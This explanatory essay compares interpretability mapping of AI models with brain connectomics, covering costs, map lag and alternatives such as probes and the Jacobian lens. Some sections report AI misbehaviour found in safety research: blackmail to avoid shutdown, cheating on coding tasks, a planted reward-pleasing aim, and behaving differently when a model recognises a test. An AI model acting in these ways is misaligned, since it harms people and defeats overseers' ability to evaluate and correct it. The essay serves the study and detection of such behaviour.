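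The translated SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. On a pair of Pythia models, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less compute than an SAE trained from scratch, even counting the compute used to learn the translation. Its features also changed direction less during training than those of a randomly initialized SAE, so some old labels might still apply, though a smaller change in direction doesn't prove the meaning stayed the same. Chen and colleagues only tested models with the same training data and similar designs, and the Pythia models had 70 million and 160 million parameters. Successive generations of frontier models are likely to differ in more ways.

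Jiralerspong and Bricken compared models from different companies, with different designs. Ordinary crosscoders tend to favour shared features, because a shared feature reduces the error for both models. The researchers therefore reserved some entries in the dictionary for each model alone. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening these features changed the models' answers as expected.

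In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the method found a feature that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which the researchers had not thought to look for. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. Diffing could reveal similarly unexpected features in a new release.

Still, most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The results also varied with the random seed. In three runs with 5% of the dictionary reserved for exclusive features, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. The researchers chose the 5% themselves, so it doesn't mean the two models share 95% of their features.

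| Change of model | Models tested | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a new seed for the SAE | Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | 30% of features matched |
| Fine-tuning into a chat model | Gemma 2 2B (Minder and colleagues) | 85% of features similar in strength, about 52% also nearly the same in direction |
| Half the weights pruned | Gemma 3 1B (*How Pruning Reshapes Features*) | Unexplained variance up from 1.1% to 2.4% |
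| Larger model of the same family | Gemma 2 2B to 9B (Chen and colleagues) | Unexplained variance up from 21% to 42% |
| Different design and developer | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | Some features shared, but no measured share |

The percentages in the table can't be compared directly. The 30% comes from comparing two separately trained dictionaries, while the 85% comes from one dictionary that a crosscoder learned for both models together. We therefore can't conclude that fine-tuning a model changes its features less than changing the seed of an SAE does.

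None of these experiments compares consecutive generations of models from one developer, which is the case that matters most for keeping pace. Gemma would be a good test case because Google DeepMind has published dictionaries for both Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Researchers could learn a translation between the two generations, use it to carry the labelled features from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, and test how many of the old labels still predict when a feature is active.

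### What reuse could save

The savings depend mostly on whether a new release is fine-tuned or newly pretrained. Suppose a laboratory maps one base model and ten successors, all the same size, and would need 800 million tokens to train each dictionary from scratch. That makes 8.8 billion tokens in total. If all ten successors are fine-tuned from the same base, and each needs only a 5-million-token update, the total is:

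800 million + 10 × 5 million = 850 million tokens

Doing one full training run instead of eleven would save about 90% of the compute. If all ten later models are newly pretrained and translation saves 30 to 50% of the compute for each, the laboratory still has to do the equivalent of six to eight full runs, which saves only 27 to 45%. In practice it would save less, because successive generations tend to take more compute to train, and a translation can't supply features that the old dictionary lacked.

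Outsiders often can't tell whether a new release has the same base model as its predecessor. The name isn't enough to tell them, and a gap of only two months doesn't rule out a new base, because a laboratory can pretrain several models in parallel. Jiralerspong and Bricken write that new releases often have new designs. A developer could make outside mapping easier by stating whether the base has changed, even if the developer kept the number of parameters secret.

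### Slower releases

Laboratories could also give mappers more time, since they decide when to release a model. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that month and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

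Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September for slowing AI progress by "an extra year or two". Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to have outside evaluators work inside the company. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. These commitments concern oversight and don't set a minimum time between releases. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and Sonnet 5.5 six days after that.

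An extra year between generations would make a large difference to map lag, because a year is longer than both the five-month lag for Haiku's graphs and the 284 days between the releases of Gemma 3 and Gemma Scope 2.

If frontier training compute stayed flat for two years, coverage would improve only modestly unless laboratories also put more effort into mapping. With chips improving at the current rate of 1.49 times a year, a fixed mapping budget would buy 2.2 times as much compute for each model after two years. OpenAI's scaling result for GPT-4 implies that the dictionary could then be only 1.6 times as large, which is still far from complete. Researchers would also have two more years to develop better methods, which could help more than cheaper chips.

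How much a delay helps also depends on what the laboratory does with the model before release. If its interpretability team can study the finished model for several months, a map could be ready on the day of release, as it was for Gemma 2 2B. But if the laboratory also uses the model internally during those months, for instance to write code or train its successor, any danger from that use begins before the map exists. Map lag counted from the public release would then be zero, even though the laboratory had used the model for months without a map.

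## Methods that do without a full map

A laboratory that can't finish a map before its next model release can ask narrower questions. Researchers have trained detectors for a single danger, studied a small part of a model's activity that strongly influences its answers, and built small models that are easier to map. None of this work tries to account for a whole frontier model.

### A probe for harmful requests

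In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help with a practical task: recognising when a user wants the model to do something harmful. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the field. A probe takes the activity h at one site in the model and computes a score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. A probe for Gemma 2 9B, the model in this test, has 3,585 numbers. A larger Gemma Scope dictionary for the same site has about 940 million.

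The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises not in the training set. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage on this test, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

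The opposite happened. On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999, meaning it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

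The SAEs had also lost some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity, the score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If these losses are on the same scale as the 0.999, the share of pairs ranked wrongly on unfamiliar prompts rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20.

Other tests had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same team, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the team found a strong simple method for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests a possible reason. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of SAE recovered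 only 7 to 9% of the features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

Smith and colleagues responded by giving basic research on SAEs a lower priority, but they didn't abandon the tool. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

The main defence of SAEs is that a probe can only find what somebody has already defined. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that SAEs may be weak at acting on known concepts but are especially good at finding unknown ones. In the Google DeepMind project itself, for example, the team found that an SAE feature for question marks separated the harmless prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the comparison, so the SAEs probably improved the linear probe's score too.

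Simpler methods can also find such flaws, for instance by checking which texts a linear probe scores highest, but they need a label to start from. Nobody would have trained a probe for the copyright refusals that model diffing found in GPT-OSS-20B. The probe results are therefore strong evidence against using SAEs to detect known concepts, but much weaker evidence against using them to search for unknown ones. Gaps in an SAE's dictionary still matter for searching, though.

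### Pragmatic interpretability

By late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed both its goals and its tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its move from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on specific safety problems. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and have a clear result. It tries simple methods first, such as prompting or probing, and more complex ones only if those fail. It regrets spending much of 2024 on improving the reconstruction and sparsity of SAEs, because nobody knew what a somewhat lower error would make possible.

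The team's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took a direction v that represents this recognition and subtracted it from the model's activity:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025) notes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method was more effective than complex ones. It was also ready before the release, whereas a full map would not have been, given the lags seen so far for Claude models.

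Critics worry that the pragmatic approach rewards the wrong work. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, if interpretability methods must beat simple ones on every task, the research that survives will be whatever scored well, even if it explained nothing. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for.

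Google DeepMind's post doesn't rule out that more ambitious work could succeed with time. But Nanda, who leads the team, is pessimistic. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarises him as believing that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows that researchers can do a lot with one direction, but they had to suspect that the model was recognising tests before they could subtract that direction. The pragmatic approach works best on problems that people have already noticed, so it complements a search for unknown features more than it replaces one.

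### Concepts the model is ready to put into words

Another way to avoid a full map is to find a small part of a network's activity that matters more than the rest. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) propose that Claude has such a part, which they call a global workspace. The term comes from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers looked for a similar function in a language model and took no position on whether the model has experiences.

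Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words the activity at a given layer makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activity affects the final layer at the same token and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 prompts, which gave one table of numbers, J, per layer. To read the activity h, they compute:

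token probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J h))

W is the model's own table for turning its final activity into a score for each token, norm rescales the activity, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable tokens are the reading. Each direction corresponds to a token from the start, so nobody has to label it.

The lens is probably very cheap compared with a set of dictionaries. Calculating J exactly takes one backward pass through the model for each dimension of the activity and each prompt. For a model like Gemma 2 9B, with prompts of an assumed 500 tokens, that comes to:

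1,000 prompts × 3,584 passes × 500 tokens × 1.8 × 10¹⁰ operations per token = 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

This is less than 0.01% of the compute used to train the model. One large SAE at every site took about 1.3%.

About 25 lens directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they never explain more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. The directions carry useful content only from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the output. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues suspect that even 25 overstates the number of separate ideas, because several words can describe the same one.

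Still, this small share has a large effect on reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

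To check that these directions are special, the team split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part held 6 to 7% of the variance. Yet when they asked the model to think of something and name it, swapping this part put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the rest. The share of variance is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model's reasoning a map covers.

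The lens also misses much of what the model does. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", it named French as the language but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also broke lines of text at about the right length, though the lens showed a character count only when someone asked for one. After the researchers removed the strongest lens directions, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero in the most severe version of the test. Anthropic writes in its public summary, *Global workspace*, that the workspace is not involved in most of what a language model does.

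The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and it doesn't show how they relate to one another, so a reading of "spider" and "legs" doesn't reveal whose legs they are. Some readings make no sense to people. Most of the evidence comes from Claude models that outsiders can't inspect, although the commentary published with the paper includes Nanda's independent replication of some findings on an open model.

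### Models trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the model instead of the mapping method. They trained small language models on Python code and limited the number of connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many units.

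The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, it removed as many units as it could while keeping the error below a set level, fixing each removed unit at its average activity. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in dense (ordinary) models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening mark, an early layer computes two signals. One is active for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the copied signal determines the closing mark.

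Another circuit tracks whether a list sits inside another list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors. Very long lists did cause errors, even in dense models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram of the circuit, because the prediction could easily have failed.

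Interpreting each circuit took roughly a researcher-day, compared with one to two hours for an attribution graph, but each circuit applies to every prompt in its task, not just one. At a day each, a thousand circuits would take about four person-years. Harder circuits could take much longer, because the three the team studied were among the simplest-looking.

The main drawback is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense one of similar ability. The team has also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and it considers readable frontier models infeasible with this method.

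It proposes building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train. A sparse equivalent would take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶, which is 6 to 63% of the compute for Grok 4. A large laboratory could supply that much compute, but the resulting model would have the abilities of a 2020 model. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so the extra compute corresponds to a delay of about three to four years. The delay would stay the same for larger models if the multiple did, but nobody has shown that it would.

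Sparse models could also help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing four-layer dense model, with bridges that translate activity between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and used a bridge to carry the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A similar edit for colons had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest building a bridge only for a narrow subject, such as deception, which would require much less compute than covering everything a frontier model does.

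*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This makes a complete weight-by-weight account of a sparse model more plausible, but the tests used small models, so they don't solve the problem of size.

### Showing that something is absent

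The objection to all these methods is that showing a model contains no dangerous mechanism seems to require examining all of it, even though a single good example can show that it contains one.

Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that earlier researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks. As the model began answering ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while it showed almost none for a comparison model. On requests unrelated to code, the lens found no such words. Forty coding prompts were enough to show that something was wrong, but an auditor who tried only other subjects would have found nothing, however many prompts they used, and might have judged the model honest.

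The objection is right about the limits of a partial search, but a complete map wouldn't necessarily be enough either. Anyone with a model's weights already has its full wiring and still can't tell whether it will cheat. To rule out a mechanism, someone would have to understand every part of the model that could contain it. The sparse circuits come close to this on a tiny scale, since the quotation-mark circuit still works with the rest of the model frozen. Nanda sees no realistic prospect of understanding frontier models well enough to give the "robust guarantees that some people want" (*Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*).

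A developer can limit a risk without proving that it is zero, though. If n independent trials produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the failure rate p is at most:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in six scenarios in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did so in 180 runs, which puts the rate in those scenarios at no more than about 1.7%. They then removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model now called the situation a test in its written reasoning in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

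The 1.7% limit therefore applied only while the model could recognise the scenario as a test, and it was weak evidence about situations the model would take to be real. The 7% isn't a real-world rate either, because removing directions alters the model and the scenarios were designed to tempt it. But the experiment showed, without a full map, that the first result was misleading, by checking one way the sample might be unrepresentative.

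Sampling also requires many trials when failures are rare. Establishing that the failure rate is at most one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and at that rate a service with a billion conversations could still have 1,000 failures. For a known danger, a linear probe avoids this problem because it takes little enough compute to run on every conversation instead of a sample.

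For unknown dangers, auditors can measure how often they find flaws that someone else has planted. Suppose they estimate a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, and their methods find 80% of planted flaws with no false alarms. After a clean audit, the chance is:

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

If they find only half of the planted flaws, the figure is 5.3%. Both figures are well above zero, but a developer can weigh them against the drawbacks of waiting.

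The lens has passed one test of this kind. It showed the words "reward" and "bias", even on unrelated prompts, in a model with a planted, hidden aim of pleasing the system that scored it in training. It showed neither word in a comparison model. Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, which would make the calculation too optimistic. Auditors would also have to remeasure their success rate on each new model, but planting a few flaws is probably much less work than mapping the whole model.

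## The cases side by side: cost, growth and time

The table below compares the brain maps with the model maps. An empty cell means no published figure was found. For the models, elapsed time is the map lag, because developers rarely disclose how long the mapping itself took.

| Case | Size | Machine cost | Human hours | Elapsed time | Coverage and its measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | 302 neurons | | | Over 10 years | All neurons, combined from several worms |
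| Female fly, 2024 | 139,255 neurons | | 66,000 | Over 10 years | All neurons in the brain |
| Male fly, 2026 | 166,700 neurons | 7 microscope-years | | 1 year for imaging | All neurons in the brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse cortex (MICrONS), 2025 | 1 mm³, 120,000 neurons | | 68,000 at most (estimate) | 9 years | 100% of the volume imaged, 1.4% of neurons with a proofread axon |
| Human cortex sample | 1 mm³, 16,000 neurons | | | | 100% of the volume imaged, 0.65% of neurons proofread |
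| Whole mouse brain, 2023 projection | 70 million neurons | $1.1 billion | 200 million to 2 billion | 10 to 17 years | All neurons (planned) |
| Whole mouse brain with PATHFINDER | 70 million neurons | $1.1 billion | 7.4 million | | All neurons (planned) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | 33.6 million entries at one site | | | 11 weeks | At least 65% of variance at that site, 60% of London boroughs |
| GPT-4, 2024 | 16 million entries at one site | | | 15 months | Predictions as good as with 10% of the training compute |
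| Gemma 2, 2024 | 31.7 million entries in 417 SAEs | 6.5 × 10²² operations | | 34 days (9B) | Every layer of two models, 2% of sites in the third |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 | 30 million features | | 1 to 2 per graph | 5 months | Satisfying insight for a quarter of the prompts tried |
| Gemma 3, 2025 | Over 1 trillion dictionary parameters | | | 284 days | Every layer of all five models |

Staff time is the biggest gap in the data on mapping AI models, while the fly figure is much better documented. According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories shared the 33 person-years of proofreading with volunteers. If the researchers had done all of it, each would have spent about 230 hours.

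The last column mixes measures that nobody can convert into one another, and even a single measure can change with the choice of denominator. Neuroscience News' *World’s Most Detailed Brain Map Built From a Grain of Brain Tissue* counts more than 200,000 cells in the MICrONS sample, including cells that are not neurons. The 1,700 proofread axons belong to 1.4% of the neurons but only 0.85% of the cells.

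The "Every layer" entry overstates progress the most, because a suite can have a dictionary at every site and still be a poor substitute for the whole model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a model's residual stream typically made its predictions as poor as those of a model with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the training compute. Studying circuits would mean inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which could make the predictions even worse.

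### What a frontier map would cost

Google DeepMind's first suite took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Suppose the same share held for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the training run for Grok 4:

0.15 × 5 × 10²⁶ = 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Anthropic's cost estimate for transcoders implies that an H100 GPU performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or half its advertised peak. At that speed and $3 an hour:

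7.5 × 10²⁵ / (5 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) = 42 million GPU-hours

42 million × $3 = $125 million

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could do this in about 17 days. The 2023 projection for the mouse connectome is $8 to 22 billion, 64 to 176 times the cost of the dictionaries. With PATHFINDER, the connectome would still cost about ten times as much as the dictionaries. The costs are similar only in the budget that assumes every claimed saving, which puts the connectome at $112 to 184 million.

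Without the extra versions, one large dictionary at each site took closer to 1.5%. That share would be $12.5 million for the frontier model, though a mixture-of-experts model would need a larger share.

On these figures, mapping a frontier model to the standard of Gemma Scope looks cheap, but nobody knows whether that standard is good enough for a much larger model, or how fast the dictionaries have to grow to maintain it.

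### Three ways a dictionary could grow

The overhead formula makes it possible to compare growth rates. Leaving out the small cost of running the text through the model:

overhead ∝ (features per dictionary / model width) × (dictionary's text / model's training text)

Training compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year. If parameters and training text share that growth equally, each grows 2.24-fold. The number of parameters scales with depth times width squared, so if depth and width grow at the same rate, each grows 1.31-fold. Chips provide 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year.

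Estimating coverage also requires a guess about how fast the number of concepts grows. If a model learns every concept that appears often enough in its training text, and concept frequencies follow Zipf's law, the number of concepts grows in proportion to the text, 2.24-fold a year. If larger models instead mostly refine the concepts that smaller models already have, coverage would be higher than estimated here.

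The table starts from the 15% overhead and $125 million above and projects them two years ahead, when training a frontier model would take 25 times as much compute. In every row except the last, the dictionary's text grows as fast as the model's training text.

| How the dictionary grows | Features | Mapping overhead | Cost | Share of concepts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With model width | × 1.7 | 15% | $1.4 billion | × 0.34 |
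| With the number of concepts | × 5 | 44% | $4.1 billion | Unchanged |
| With training compute | × 25 | 219% | $21 billion | × 5 |
| Tenfold a year to reach rare concepts, with tenfold more text | × 100 | 17,500% | $1.6 trillion | × 20 |

**Growth with model width.** This is the only case in which the overhead stays constant. A laboratory could report the same 15% overhead every year, but after two years it would be spending eleven times as much, and the share of concepts its dictionaries covered would have fallen by two-thirds.

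**Growth with training compute.** Coverage rises fivefold, but by the second year the laboratory would spend more than twice as much on dictionaries as on the model. Reusing old dictionaries helps only briefly. The overhead in this case grows 3.8-fold a year, so a method that halved the cost would offset about six months of that growth.

If the number of features and the amount of text both grow tenfold each year to reach rare concepts, the compute needed would exceed any plausible budget within two years.

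If the starting figure is 1.5% instead of 15%, every overhead and cost in the table is ten times smaller. Keeping coverage unchanged would then take 4.4% of training compute after two years, or about $410 million. Reaching the rare concepts would still take 17 times as much compute as training the model. A large developer therefore seems able to afford to hold coverage at a low level, but not to bring it close to complete by training ever larger dictionaries.

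A mouse brain doesn't grow, so any fall in the cost per neuron reduces the total cost of mapping it. Later maps could also cost much less than the first. Payne suggests that once a project has paid for development and microscopes, each further connectome might cost tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps as little as $10 million. His organisation is developing the method this estimate depends on, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Still, repetition could lower the cost of mapping mouse brains in a way that it can't for AI models if each new one is much larger than the last.

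### Lag against lifespan

Dividing the map lag by the time until a model's successor was released shows how late the map appeared relative to that release. A ratio below 1 means the map appeared while the model was still current. The table counts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) and GPT-4o (May 2024) as successors.

| Model | Map lag | Time to successor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
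| Gemma 2 9B | 34 days | 256 days | 0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 months | 12 months | 0.4 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 11 weeks | 108 days | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 284 days | 386 days | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 450 days | 426 days | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, with an 11-week lag | 77 days | 60 days | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, with a 5-month lag | 150 days | 60 days | 2.5 |

Most maps of real models came out in time. The last two rows are hypothetical, and they look worse because they assume a shorter model lifetime, not slower mapping.

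Since then, there have been signs of both faster and slower development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. Faster improvement need not mean more frequent releases, but if model lifespans halved and the lag stayed the same, every ratio in the table would double.

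Weeks later, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, according to Barkha Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Adding that six-week delay to Opus 5's 60 days would give 102 days, and an 11-week lag would then have a ratio of 0.75. A five-month lag would still be too long, with a ratio of 1.5. Vishal Mathur (2026) adds in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models. A lasting pause would matter more than the training delay, but Barkha Mathur's fuller account of the same announcement mentions only the delay.

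Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. During this time it won't use the model for research on making AI more capable, though alignment and safety work may go ahead. That would give interpretability researchers a head start, but two weeks is less than half the shortest lag in the table. Dario Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Ninety days would be long enough for a map that took 11 weeks.

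People can also keep using a model after a newer one has overtaken it. In December 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, thezvi reported in *AI #197* still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. A map finished after a model like that had lost its lead would still be useful to the people who depend on the model.

### Labour with and without automation

| Task | By hand | With automation |
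|---|---|---|
| Proofread a mouse brain | 100,000 to 1 million person-years | 3,700 person-years |
| Read graphs for a million prompts | 500 to 1,000 person-years | 125 person-years of review |
| Label 30 million features | 1,250 person-years | $6,000 to $2.8 million, plus 83 hours of checks |
| Label a billion features | 42,000 person-years | $200,000 to $92 million, plus 83 hours of checks |

Hand labelling is assumed to take five minutes per feature, and the 83 hours pay for checking a random sample of 1,000 labels.

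*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that only 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on taking models apart in this way. They would need 200 to 400 years to label a billion features by hand. With automated first drafts, they could review a million attribution graphs in about a year.

Automation seems to have helped labelling far more than proofreading, but the work in the two columns has different results. Proofreaders correct the errors they find, so their work improves the map, whereas checking 1,000 labels corrects almost nothing. If a billion labels had a 10% error rate, about 100 million would still be wrong after the check.

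The work of reading graphs depends mainly on how many prompts researchers want to explain, not on the size of the model, which is an advantage as models grow. However, a larger model may produce more complicated graphs.

### Where the comparison with a brain breaks down

Interpretability's most obvious advantage is that researchers can copy a model exactly, repeat an experiment on the copy and correct a wrong label the same day. Connectomics researchers can't experiment on a brain once they have sliced it, and they can't replace a lost slice.

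Connectomes go out of date more slowly than maps of AI models. The fly connectome will still describe the same fly in twenty years, and later researchers can add to it. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet describes a model that few people have any reason to use now, so its lasting value is mostly in its methods and any findings that carry over to later models.

Because of these differences, the two prices cover different work. A finished connectome shows which neurons connect, and for a model the weights already provide that information. The $125 million for dictionaries would pay for the next stage, identifying the parts and their functions. A mouse project would still have to do that work after spending billions on the connectome.

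A map can be complete only if there is something to count. Connectomics clearly has the advantage here because it can count neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that in interpretability, different teams' feature maps of the same model differed, and features that had seemed well defined turned out to be vague.

That may be changing. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that they can study most neurons directly, without a dictionary. His main historical case is InceptionV1, an early image model with almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He reports that after ordinary changes to the model's design, with its size and training data kept the same, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

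For language models, he estimates from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. (A neuron's poles are presumably its positive and negative activity, counted separately.) If he is right, the cost estimates change completely. The model has 64 layers with 25,600 MLP neurons each, or about 3.3 million poles. At the rates for labelling features, labelling all of them would cost about $700, and carefully labelling and scoring them would cost $300,000. The number of neurons grows with depth times width, which is only 1.7-fold a year under the growth rates above, so the cost of labelling would fall relative to the cost of training.

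There are good reasons not to rely on this yet. Cammarata, who works for Goodfire, calls it a working hypothesis. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers it an important update but points out that the 90% can't be directly compared with an earlier figure of 1.7%. When OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, only 0.3% of the descriptions scored well, but the model, tools and standard were all different. A neuron with one main job also isn't a circuit, so someone would still have to work out how 3.3 million labelled parts combine to produce an answer.

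Both kinds of map are incomplete. A connectome usually doesn't include brain activity, though MICrONS is an exception. According to Princeton University (2025), its researchers recorded the mouse's brain activity while showing it short video clips, then mapped the same tissue. Researchers who study AI models can record any of a model's activity, but the dictionaries they use to describe it fail to reconstruct part of it.

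Gaps in a connectome are easier to find and fix than gaps in a map of an AI model's features. An unproofread axon has a location, so a team can count what is left and correct it, whereas a missing feature leaves only unexplained activity, mixed with noise and the errors of other features. The usual scores can also hide missing features. Bushnaq points out that a dictionary that captured only half or even a tenth of a model's features might worsen the model's average prediction error only slightly. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic, a pioneer of interpretability, as saying that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

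Interpretability researchers have much better access to the networks they study, while connectomics researchers have a much clearer idea of when their work will be finished. Access probably matters more for cost, but interpretability's lack of an endpoint is the more serious problem for any claim to have checked a whole system.

### The race and the 2027 goal

Amodei makes the best-known case for urgency in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He describes "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and worries that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considers it basically unacceptable for people not to know how such systems work.

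The essay gives Anthropic's goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei himself bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. Missing the more ambitious 2027 goal would therefore not prove his forecast wrong.

He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet but that even a small model might have a billion or more concepts, so he wasn't claiming that the map was nearly complete. Those figures would put coverage at about 3%. The largest dictionary had only 12 million live features, which would lower coverage to about 1.2%.

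Amodei wanted something like a medical scan, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. His evidence included an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but finding a single planted flaw is little evidence that the tools can find "most model problems". Amodei also argued that the race isn't all or nothing, because each advance makes it possible to diagnose more. That is a fair point, and it means the goal depends less on full coverage than the word "race" suggests.

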